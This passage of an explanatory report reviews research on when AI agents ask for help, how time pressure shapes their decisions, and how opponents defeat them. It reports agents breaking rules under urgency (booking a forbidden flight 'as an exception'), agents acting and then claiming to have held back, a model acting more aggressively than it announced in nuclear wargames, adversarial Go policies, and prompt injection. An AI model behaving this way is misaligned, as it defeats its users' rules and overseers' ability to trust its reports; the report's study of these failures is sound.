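μ₁(*x*₁, *y*₁) × μ₂(*x*₂, *y*₂) × … × μ_T(*x*_T, *y*_T)

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as *T* grows, along with the share of rounds on which the agent asks for help. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

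The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to new situations. The model assumes what its inventors call local generalization. If π(*x*) is the mentor's action for input *x*, then for any other input *x*′,

|μₜ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μₜ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖

where *L* is a constant. In words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again, and the extra risk grows at most in proportion to the distance between the situations.

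Even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of rounds is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky. Which action is risky varies independently from section to section, so an answer in one gives no information about the next. Both actions are safe at the boundaries, which lets the payoffs change smoothly between sections. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them and is wrong about half the time.

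Small risks add up in this construction. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, *L* = 1 and an agent that asks 1,000 questions, a wrong action carries an average risk of only one in 40,000. But the agent has no answer for at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of surviving them all is about one in 77,000. The proof works only if the number of sections grows more slowly than the number of rounds. With as many sections as rounds, each mistake would carry so little risk that the agent would have a fair chance of survival.

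The impossible case arises only when the mentor's decisions follow no pattern that carries over between sections. An agent can satisfy both requirements if the mentor's policy comes from a known family that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. For example, a security analyst might isolate any machine whose risk score exceeds some cutoff. Once the agent learns that the analyst would isolate a machine scoring 50, it knows the analyst would also isolate any machine with a higher score.

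Two standard measures of how simple a family is are the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the family contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. A finite VC dimension is enough for the proof if an adversary can influence the inputs but can't control them too precisely. If the adversary can choose each input exactly, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes the adversary can force on a good learner.

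The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. On randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every candidate that was wrong. On other rounds, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight. It takes the action that candidate proposes only if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor.

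The proof bounds the number of mistakes and the harm each can do, then multiplies the two. Let ε be a small number that sets how strict the algorithm is, and let *n* be the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The weights keep the number of mistakes to roughly *T*ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The similarity test limits the extra risk from each mistake to *L* · ε^(1/*n*). The product of these bounds approaches zero if ε shrinks fast enough as *T* grows. But if ε shrinks too fast, almost every situation counts as unfamiliar and the agent asks for help all the time. The rest of the proof shows that some rate meets both conditions.

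**Irreversible dynamics.** In the 2024 model, the mentor and the agent face the same sequence of inputs. In the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, each action can change which situations come next, possibly permanently. The agent is never reset and has to earn rewards as well as survive. Regret now compares the agent's run with the run the mentor would have had from the same starting point, so if the agent ends up in Hell when the mentor would have reached Heaven, the lost reward counts as regret.

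The proof splits this regret into the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have, and the loss from acting worse than the mentor in the situations the agent does reach. An agent with the earlier guarantee departs from the mentor's path only with a small total probability, *R*. Even a permanent departure loses at most one unit of reward per round, so the two losses total at most (*T* + 1) · *R*. Since *R* approaches zero, the average loss per round does too. This guarantee is weaker than the one about catastrophe, because the total loss of reward can keep growing.

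### What the mentor has to be like

These theorems guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%, the agent's will approach 90%. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no mentor for it is almost perfectly safe. That would exclude much of trading and most military crises.

The mentor must also answer every question within the same round, before the situation changes. Even if people can respond that quickly, which would need to be tested, the number of questions is a problem. The limit on questions in the 2025 paper grows in proportion to *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *T* is the number of decisions and *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe each situation. Ignoring constants, a million decisions would allow for about 32,000 questions if *n* were one and about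 530,000 if it were ten. Describing the logs of a company network takes far more than ten numbers. According to the paper, this growth is barely slower than asking every time, but an initial set of recorded examples could reduce it.

Judging similarity may be the hardest requirement to meet in a contested environment. The algorithm needs an exact measure of how far the current situation is from earlier ones, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has built such a detector, and an opponent makes the problem harder. A fraudster tries to make a false invoice look like earlier genuine ones, so the most dangerous input may also look the most familiar. The theorems cover an adversary who chooses the inputs, but not one who fools the distance measure. They also assume that the agent observes its situation completely, but an intruder on a network tries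 to stay hidden. The results are better read as an explanation of why an agent should ask about unfamiliar cases than as a safety guarantee for any current system.

### When waiting does the damage

In the land example, doing nothing keeps every option open, but waiting removes options when ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that an attacker can demand payment, is spreading across a server. More files may be permanently lost with each minute of delay, whereas the defender can mostly undo disconnecting the server. A rule to do nothing when in doubt would therefore lead the agent to the irreversible outcome.

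The same kind of calculation still works if it includes the harm done during the delay. In an invented example, an agent sees files changing rapidly and isn't sure whether the cause is an attack or a legitimate compression job. Disconnecting the server by mistake costs 20 in lost business. An attack destroys files worth 15 per minute, and a check that settles the question takes two minutes. If *p* is the probability of an attack, disconnecting now has an expected cost of 20(1 − *p*), and checking first has an expected cost of 30*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.4. The agent should therefore disconnect at once if the probability is 90%, at an expected cost of 2 instead of 27, and check first if it is 5%, at an expected cost of 1.5 instead of 19.

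The agent can often take a reversible step first, then ask before taking a permanent one. Here it could disconnect the server, at the risk of alerting the attacker, and let a person decide whether to wipe it. Any agent that asks a question needs a default behaviour until the answer arrives, and that default doesn't have to be doing nothing.

### Do language-model agents ask and hold back at the right moments?

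Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether models recognize when they should stop or ask for help. In most of them, asking does no harm and simulated users answer at once, so the experiments measure whether an agent notices a problem, but not whether it weighs the downsides of waiting. The three main experiments used models available by May 2026, and newer models may do better.

Early results were poor even without tools. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), AI assistants scored 24% on average for asking clarifying questions. The newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%, while 12 older ones scored below 10%.

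Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task. For example, a database task might ask for the number of "quick" pit stops without defining quick. The agents could question a simulated colleague, which answered only questions about these gaps. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, first with full information and then when the agent had to decide what to ask. It also shows the share of gaps the agent asked about.

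| Model | Database: full information | Database: must ask | Database: gaps found | Software: full information | Software: must ask | Software: gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

Success rates fell partly because the researchers kept only tasks that models almost always failed without asking for help, and because one unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of finding each gap, it would find all four in a typical task only about 14% of the time. The share of gaps found is a fairer measure of judgement, but it is still low, and no model found even half the gaps in software tasks.

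The reasons differed between models. The GPT models mostly proceeded on a wrong belief without noticing any gap. Claude noticed more often, but in 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. An agent also can't ask all its questions at the start, because many gaps become apparent only during the work. Given only the written description of a database task, Claude found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database.

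But questions are worth less when agents ask them late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in more than 6,000 runs in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, by giving agents incomplete instructions and supplying the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. They attribute this loss of value to the agent committing itself as it acts. If *C*(*t*) is the fraction of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depended on the missing fact, the value left at *t* is at most (1 − *C*(*t*)) times the original value.

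On one of the three sets of tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal scored 0.40, and agents that knew it from the start scored 0.80. Learning it after 10% of the steps gave 0.78, but learning it after 30% gave only 0.50, and after 70% nothing. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly. It still helped slightly at the halfway point, but agents that received it after 90% of the steps scored 0.25, below the 0.33 they reached without it. On a set of coding tasks, however, learning about a missing rule after 90% of the steps still raised the score from 0.56 to 0.68. Some of these averages rest on very few tasks, so the general decline is more reliable than any exact cutoff.

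Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide whether and when to ask questions, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude. By then, knowing the goal had lost most of its value.

An agent most needs to hold back when its next step can't be undone. For *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks, with the two tasks in each pair differing in one detail. The agent should complete one of them. The other has a problem, such as a contradiction or a missing tool, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right. Across 17 models, agents passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those where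 they should have refused or asked. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%.

In runs that called for restraint, agents failed in three ways, not all of which did harm. In 17.8% of these runs, the agent took no wrong action but didn't explain why, which left the user without a warning. In another 19.7%, it neither stopped nor objected. In the remaining failures, 2.6% of runs, the agent acted and then said it had held back, which is the most worrying result. In one task, the agent was told to cancel and rebook a flight under contradictory conditions, and seven models cancelled the flight before mentioning the contradiction.

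The agents were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They passed 58.5% of the should-stop tasks that involved making a change and 61.8% of those that only called for a report. By Bernanke's rule, a larger possible loss should have made them more cautious. A lack of information did not explain every failure. When the trouble appeared only during the work, the agent had already seen the evidence in 74% of the failures and carried on. These figures come from one run per task in machine-generated environments, with another model judging the final responses, but human reviewers approved at least 94% of a sample of the pairs.

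An agent can also ask too many questions. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, define a question as unnecessary when one action is acceptable under every possible reading of the user's wishes. The agent should then take that action. It should ask only when each reading is feasible but no single action suits them all, and it should propose changing the request when nothing can satisfy it. In tests on tasks such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments, models often intervened although a justified action was available. In economics, too, information has no value if it can't change the decision, and asking for it takes time.

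Training can improve these judgements. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with 0.3 points for each question that found a gap, deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and added a final reward for the share of gaps found. The trained model asked better questions and completed more of the tasks it had not seen in training. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. But a question about a date format earned the same 0.3 points as one about an irreversible deletion, so the reward did not teach the model to judge which gaps were worth stopping for.

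## What does time pressure do to an agent's decisions?

Thinking also takes time, so delay can worsen an agent's results even when it doesn't stop to ask anyone a question. Researchers can measure this effect with tests in which the environment keeps changing while the agent thinks.

Time pressure can also mean a deadline. An agent may have all the computing time it needs for each step but only a few steps left, or a user may insist that the job is urgent. This kind of pressure can affect whether an agent follows its rules and, in simulated crises, how far it escalates.

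### Thinking while the world moves

The Real-Time Reasoning Gym, Wen and colleagues' test that applies a default action whenever the agent is late, has three games. In Freeway, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, it eats food that soon disappears, and it gets trapped more easily as its body grows. In Overcooked, it makes soup with a partner that follows its own script.

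The clock in these games counts tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces. A model takes nearly the same time over each token, so the count measures thinking time without depending on the hardware. The game advances one step every 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens. At the speed that Wen and colleagues measured for the Chinese developer DeepSeek's service, a step lasts from about 25 minutes down to about three. These games are very slow by human standards, but a model that reasons at length can still run out of time.

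A reactive agent chooses one action in every step and limits its thinking to fit within that step. A planning agent thinks for as long as it needs and then produces a series of moves, which the software carries out in order. Wen and colleagues mostly used DeepSeek-V3 as the reactive agent and DeepSeek-R1 as the planning agent. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers, while DeepSeek-V3 does not. Scores run from 0 to 1.

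The planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 with the slowest clock to 0.05 with the fastest. The reactive agent did about equally well at every speed, but at 8,000 tokens per step its score fell from 0.89 on the easy versions of the games to 0.15 on the hard ones. One game of Snake shows both weaknesses. The reactive agent went for the nearest food and was bound to crash three moves later. The planning agent had worked out that this food was a trap, but it was still reasoning about where the snake had been two steps earlier.

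Cutting off R1's reasoning at the limit did not solve the problem. R1 scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3, because its interrupted reasoning usually contained no usable move. Wen and colleagues also had R1 write a small program to play for it. This helped in Freeway, which has a simple algorithmic solution, but did worse than choosing moves directly in the other two games.

Their own design, AgileThinker, runs both models at once. The planner reasons without interruption. Towards the end of each step, the reactive model looks at the current state, reads what the planner has written so far, and picks a move. A half-finished analysis is often useful because some of its conclusions, such as which food is a trap, remain true after the snake has moved. AgileThinker scored 0.90 with the slowest clock, 0.58 with the fastest, and 0.50 on the hard games. Running two models therefore improved scores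 a lot when time was short, and lowered them almost not at all when it was plentiful.

The advantage also held when Wen and colleagues used real time, with six minutes per move:

| Agent | Overcooked | Snake | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Reactive | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Both together (AgileThinker) | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The designer still has to decide how much of each step to reserve for the reactive model. With too few tokens, the reactive model can't make use of the plan, but with too many, it leaves some unused and misses the planner's latest reasoning. The best allowance was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games, close to the most the reactive model used when it had no limit.

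None of the three games has an opponent. A competent opponent would change tactics while the planner was deliberating, so the half-finished plan would probably go out of date sooner. The main results also depend on DeepSeek's models, because AgileThinker has to read the planner's reasoning, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not make their models' reasoning available. Faster models will improve the scores at any given clock speed, but the trade-off will remain in a contest against other fast models, because the environment will also change faster.

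### When a smaller, faster model wins

Instead of limiting how long a model thinks, a designer can use a model that produces each token faster but makes worse decisions. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, studied this choice. They write the total reward as

*r* = Σₜ *R*(*a*ₜ₊Δ | *E*ₜ₊Δ)

where Δ is the time the agent takes to answer, *a* is its action and *E* is the state of the environment when the action takes effect. In an ordinary benchmark, *E* doesn't change during Δ, so only the quality of the action counts.

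The trading benchmark replays second-by-second data for Nvidia and Amazon shares from 5 August 2024, when stock markets fell sharply worldwide. When the gap between buying and selling prices is wide enough to offer a profit, every agent gets the same information. The simulated exchange then ranks the agents by how quickly they respond and gives the fastest the best price. The other benchmark is the video game Street Fighter, in which two models fight each other in real time.

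The models all came from the Qwen2.5 family and had between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Smaller models answer faster. Using less precise numbers also speeds up a model, because most of its work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Going from 16 bits per number to eight can double the speed with almost no loss of quality. Going to four bits can make the model up to four times as fast but often ruins its answers.

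The method that Kang and colleagues propose, FPX, mixes the two lower precisions. It first measures how much each layer of the model suffers at four bits:

ε = ‖*A*₁₆ − *A*₄‖ ÷ ‖*A*₁₆‖

Here *A*₁₆ and *A*₄ are the layer's outputs at 16 and four bits, so ε is the size of the error relative to the 16-bit output. FPX then switches the layers with the smallest errors to four bits and keeps the rest at eight. The designer chooses what share of layers to switch, depending on how much speed the task needs.

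| Task | Model | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 14 billion, 16-bit | 1,302 ms | +17.2% in a day |
| Trading | 14 billion, 8-bit | 801 ms | +23.1% |
| Trading | 14 billion, mixed | 713 ms | +26.5% |
| Trading | 7 billion, 16-bit | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| Trading | 7 billion, 8-bit | 394 ms | −12.9% |
| Street Fighter | 7 billion, 8-bit | 394 ms | rating −0.44 |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion, 8-bit | 222 ms | rating 2.19 |
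| Street Fighter | 3 billion, mixed | 195 ms | rating 5.99 |
| Street Fighter | 1.5 billion, 8-bit | 142 ms | rating −1.25 |

In trading, speed helped only the model that already made good decisions. The middle-sized model answered in half the time of the largest but still lost money. It lost more at 8-bit precision than at 16-bit, perhaps because it made bad trades faster, though the lower precision may also have made its decisions slightly worse.

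In Street Fighter, the three-billion-parameter model beat the larger one because the game needs little strategy. The smallest model was the fastest but played too badly to benefit from its speed. The game also accepts only about five actions per second, so answering in less than 200 milliseconds gains nothing. A smaller, faster model therefore wins when it is good enough at the task and the extra speed makes a difference in that environment.

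Performance also dropped suddenly when the compression went too far. The largest model earned 26.5% with a fifth of its layers at four bits, 12.9% with two fifths, and nothing with three fifths, because its answers were useless. The three-billion-parameter model won 80% of its fights against its 16-bit version with 30% of its layers at four bits, but only 12.5% with 60%. An engineer who tunes an agent for speed in a calm period could compress it almost to the point where performance drops, without noticing.

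The exact optimum is less reliable than this general pattern. Kang and colleagues tried several settings on each benchmark and reported the best one, which makes their method look better than it is. With 40 matches per pairing, win rates of 77.5% and 80% differ by a single match. The 26% return came from two stocks on one turbulent trading day, so it can't be used to predict what such an agent would earn in a real market, where other traders would react to it.

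### When the rules get in the way

An agent that is running late can also save time by breaking a rule. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) examines whether agents do this when nobody is attacking them or asking them to misbehave.

The first experiments used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans a trip within a set of constraints. One version extended the task from the usual 10–20 steps to more than 50 and gave the agent no feedback. Another made the tools unreliable, with temporary errors, incomplete answers and small formatting inconsistencies. Both changes lowered the share of constraints that the agents met. The share fell more for the user's explicit requirements, such as a budget, than for common-sense ones, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. These results don't show that the agents sacrificed constraints to make progress, because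 a model may simply lose track of a budget it last read 50 steps ago.

The main experiment set up a conflict between a rule and a goal. In one task, the user urgently had to be in Tokyo by 9 a.m., the rules prohibited air travel, and the fastest train arrived five hours late. The correct response was to explain that the request was impossible. The agent searched the rail routes, tried again, and then wrote that it had to put the user's arrival first and book a flight "as an exception". When the request contained no urgent language, the agent met the same obstacle but apologized and refused. Jiang and Tang built similar conflicts into two other benchmarks, for web browsing and tool use, and into a medical scenario.

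They measured adherence as the share of applicable rules that the agent satisfied at each step, averaged over the run:

| Model | Low pressure | High pressure | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 | 0.322 | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 | 28% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 | 0.397 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | 23% |

All five models followed fewer rules under pressure. GPT-4o also succeeded more often, with its success rate rising from 0.609 to 0.690, which fits the idea that it was breaking rules to get the job done. But Gemini's success rate fell from 0.663 to 0.585, so breaking rules did not always pay. (A justified refusal of an impossible task also counted as a success.)

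Jiang and Tang conclude that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because a stronger model can write a more convincing excuse. Their evidence is a score from 0 to 5 for how elaborately each model justified its violations. Qwen3-8B got 1.6 and GPT-4o got 4.6, but GPT-4o was also the judge, and they acknowledge that it may favour reasoning like its own. The adherence figures give their conclusion little support. GPT-4o's adherence fell by about the same proportion as the smallest model's, and both stronger models followed more rules under high pressure than the other three did under low pressure. Good excuses may make violations harder for a supervisor to spot, but that doesn't mean they make violations more common.

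Stating the rules more prominently did not improve GPT-4o's adherence under high pressure, which was 0.511 with the reminders and 0.545 without them. Adherence was 0.529 when the model criticized its own plan. Jiang and Tang had more success with "pressure isolation", in which the part of the agent that makes the plan never receives the urgent language or the tool failures. This raised Gemini's adherence under high pressure from 0.468 to 0.558, but GPT-4o's only from 0.545 to 0.561. However, urgency is sometimes real in the environments where isolation would be most useful, and a planner without that information can't take the consequences of delay into account.

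Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, report the same table of results, so the two papers amount to one experiment. The second adds a simple model of pressure:

*P* = σ((*W* ÷ *r*) × *M*)

*W* is the work still needed to reach the goal, *r* is the number of steps left in the agent's budget, and *M* is a multiplier for how urgent the user makes the task sound. σ describes how sensitive a particular model is. In this account, the agent chooses the action that minimizes *P* times the chance of failure, plus a fixed penalty λ if the action breaks a rule. If obeying the rule is certain to fail and breaking it is certain to succeed, the agent breaks it once *P* exceeds λ.

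Suppose an agent has eight steps of work left and 20 steps in which to do it, so *W* ÷ *r* is 0.4. If its tools fail for the next ten steps, the ratio doubles to 0.8, and after three more failures it passes 1, so the agent can no longer finish in time. If the first five steps all succeed instead, the agent has three steps of work left and 15 steps to do it in, and the ratio falls to 0.2. Pressure therefore rises only if the agent falls behind. Jiang and colleagues also infer that pressure must grow without limit as the budget runs out, even if nothing goes wrong, but their formula doesn't imply this.

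The paper presents the formula as a conceptual aid, and its experiment didn't measure the quantities in it. The experiment also used models from 2025 or earlier and tasks designed to make rules and goals conflict, so the size of the drop in rule-following isn't an estimate of what happens in ordinary work. The direction of the effect is better supported, because every model tested followed fewer rules when an urgent goal conflicted with them. Reminders did not reliably fix this.

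### Deadlines in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have also studied decisions with higher stakes than breaking a no-flights rule, in which the actions available to models include nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues summarize two such studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models lead invented nations and found that most of them escalated, often suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

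In a more elaborate simulation that Payne published in February 2026, three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once. Before each simultaneous move, both sides assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do and announced an intention, which they were free to ignore.

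The models chose from 30 actions described only in words, and the software gave each action a value the models could not see. Eight actions were concessions, with values down to −95 for complete surrender. A return to pre-crisis positions had a value of 0, full conventional war 100, the first use of a nuclear weapon 450, and an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities 1,000. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that moved it one to three rungs up the escalation ladder. Accidents happened in 86% of games.

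Nine games could run for up to 40 turns with no deadline in the story. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the end won if neither side had already scored a knockout. The models' records, leaving out games against themselves, were very different in the two groups:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 (33%) |
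| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, and its opponents learned they could push it. The median of its highest action per game was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward). With a deadline, the median was 900 (between a threat to destroy major cities and a final warning). In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright. In another game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", and used a tactical nuclear weapon.

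Two of GPT-5.2's games ended in all-out nuclear war because accidents escalated the actions it chose, which were a final warning in one game and a campaign of several tactical strikes in the other. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, and Claude never went beyond threatening it.

Claude's announcements were not always honest. Its actions matched them 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle range, where nuclear use begins, its actions were more aggressive than announced in 70% of cases. Threats also did little to calm the other side, which de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight concessions. The most accommodating thing the models did was return to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, in about 7% of decisions.

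### How much of this result survives?

A deadline in this simulation limits the number of turns, not the time for thinking, so the games provide no evidence about latency. A gamble on the last turn may be reasonable, because a player who is sure to lose has nothing left to protect unless nuclear devastation counts as worse than defeat in the game.

The stories also differed between the two groups of games. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts of power between nations, and Payne did not also run these stories with a deadline. In one deadline story, the leader was told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that, with the regime's survival at stake, "all options must be considered". Payne concedes that the design can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story, but argues that each model's style was consistent enough across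 stories to make the deadline the more likely cause. The best support for this is a contest over mineral deposits, whose story contained no recommendation of nuclear action. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games there and won both, but two games are very few.

The win records are also weak evidence. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins were spread at random over its 12 games, all six would fall in the eight deadline games about 3% of the time. The same calculation for Claude also gives 3%, but the two results are not independent, because three of GPT-5.2's deadline wins were against Claude.

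The scoring is a more serious problem for the finding about concessions. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, so a side that made a concession lost ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Threats to destroy cities also counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded using one. The models didn't see the numbers, but they saw who was gaining ground. Their refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence about what models would do where a compromise could leave both sides better off.

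The models were also playing leaders whose profiles may have made all three models more aggressive. One profile described a dramatic and unpredictable risk-taker, and the other described an intellectual anxious about looking weak. The profiles don't explain the differences between models, because each model played both leaders and kept much of its own style.

Developers have since released newer versions of all three models, so the win rates and "personalities" that Payne describes are mostly of historical interest. Despite all these objections, the games support a more modest conclusion. An evaluator who had run only the set of games in which GPT-5.2 looked restrained would have badly misjudged it, because it used or threatened to use nuclear weapons in every game of the other set. This is true whether the deadline, the story or both caused the difference. One clear example is enough to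 show it, so the small number of games matters less.

### The same choices without a game

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues also includes GPT-5.2 but has no opponent, score or later turns. The model recommends one of five responses to a crisis: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Across 76 escalation scenarios, each of the eight models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of its answers. Each recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

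By contrast, Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. Part of the difference arises because Payne counts games instead of answers. An average game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision independently carried even a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one use. Payne's category also includes every action valued at 450 or more, two of which are threats. Even so, the opponents, the scoring and the more dramatic stories probably account for much of the gap.

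Jensen and colleagues tested one form of pressure on otherwise identical scenarios, which Payne's design couldn't do. They added statements that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. Because the added text mentions a nuclear strike, some of the increase may come from that suggestion rather than the pressure. The benchmark did not test deadlines, so its results can't confirm or refute Payne's main result, but they are a reason to doubt that alarming language alone would produce as large a change as Payne found.

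The country the model was advising mattered more. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies, and without answers from human experts there is no way to tell how much of it is reasonable.

Models were also more willing to hold back when doing so did not lower a score. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the listed options and write their own. The models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across the whole benchmark, their alternatives often combined options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Payne's list of actions had no such option, although the models could attach conditions to their announcements.

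In 24% of the escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some of its five runs of the same prompt and a non-nuclear option in others. GPT-5.2 did so in 21%. An official with time to ask only once might therefore get a nuclear recommendation that the model would not have given on another run.

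## How do opponents defeat a capable agent?

An agent's average performance is a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent, because an opponent can look for its worst case and repeat it. Game theorists measure this risk as exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent gains against a fixed policy than it could gain against perfect play. For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. This player breaks even on average against opponents who choose evenly. But an opponent who always chooses paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 points per round.

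Researchers can't calculate exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. But they can train an opponent to exploit a particular program, and the opponent's results give a lower bound on that program's exploitability.

### How superhuman Go programs lost to weak players

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It could also check what KataGo's network would do in any position.

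The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured it. This adversary won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a level at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

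Both adversaries lose to human amateurs because they are good only at exploiting KataGo's mistakes. Human experts have learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

Go should be one of the easier domains to defend. The opponent has few legal moves, and people can teach a beginner to counter the ring attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

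- **Training on the known attack.** KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training. The improved KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, with 8% of the computing used for the defence, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computing, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.
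- **A different kind of neural network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program on another architecture, in case the original type of network was causing the weakness. It lost to ring attacks too.

The defences reliably stopped attacks that KataGo had already seen, and made new ones somewhat harder to find when KataGo searched deeply, but none removed the weakness. The attackers could practise for as long as they liked against a copy that never changed, which was an important advantage. A company that updates its agent and blocks suspicious users gives an opponent fewer chances. But many agents run on models that anyone can download or rent, so an opponent can often practise in private.

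### Routes open to an opponent

An adversary in Go can only make legal moves, and it wins by exploiting its opponent's predictable habits. An agent with tools also reads, remembers and exchanges messages, which gives an adversary several more ways to attack it.

One way to defeat a capable agent is to corrupt what it observes, for example with a false price or a forged news report. The agent may then reason correctly from false facts to a harmful action. Because the false information contains no commands, a filter that looks for suspicious commands won't detect it.

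Another method is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. It works because the model receives its user's request and the web page as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably shows who has the right to give orders.

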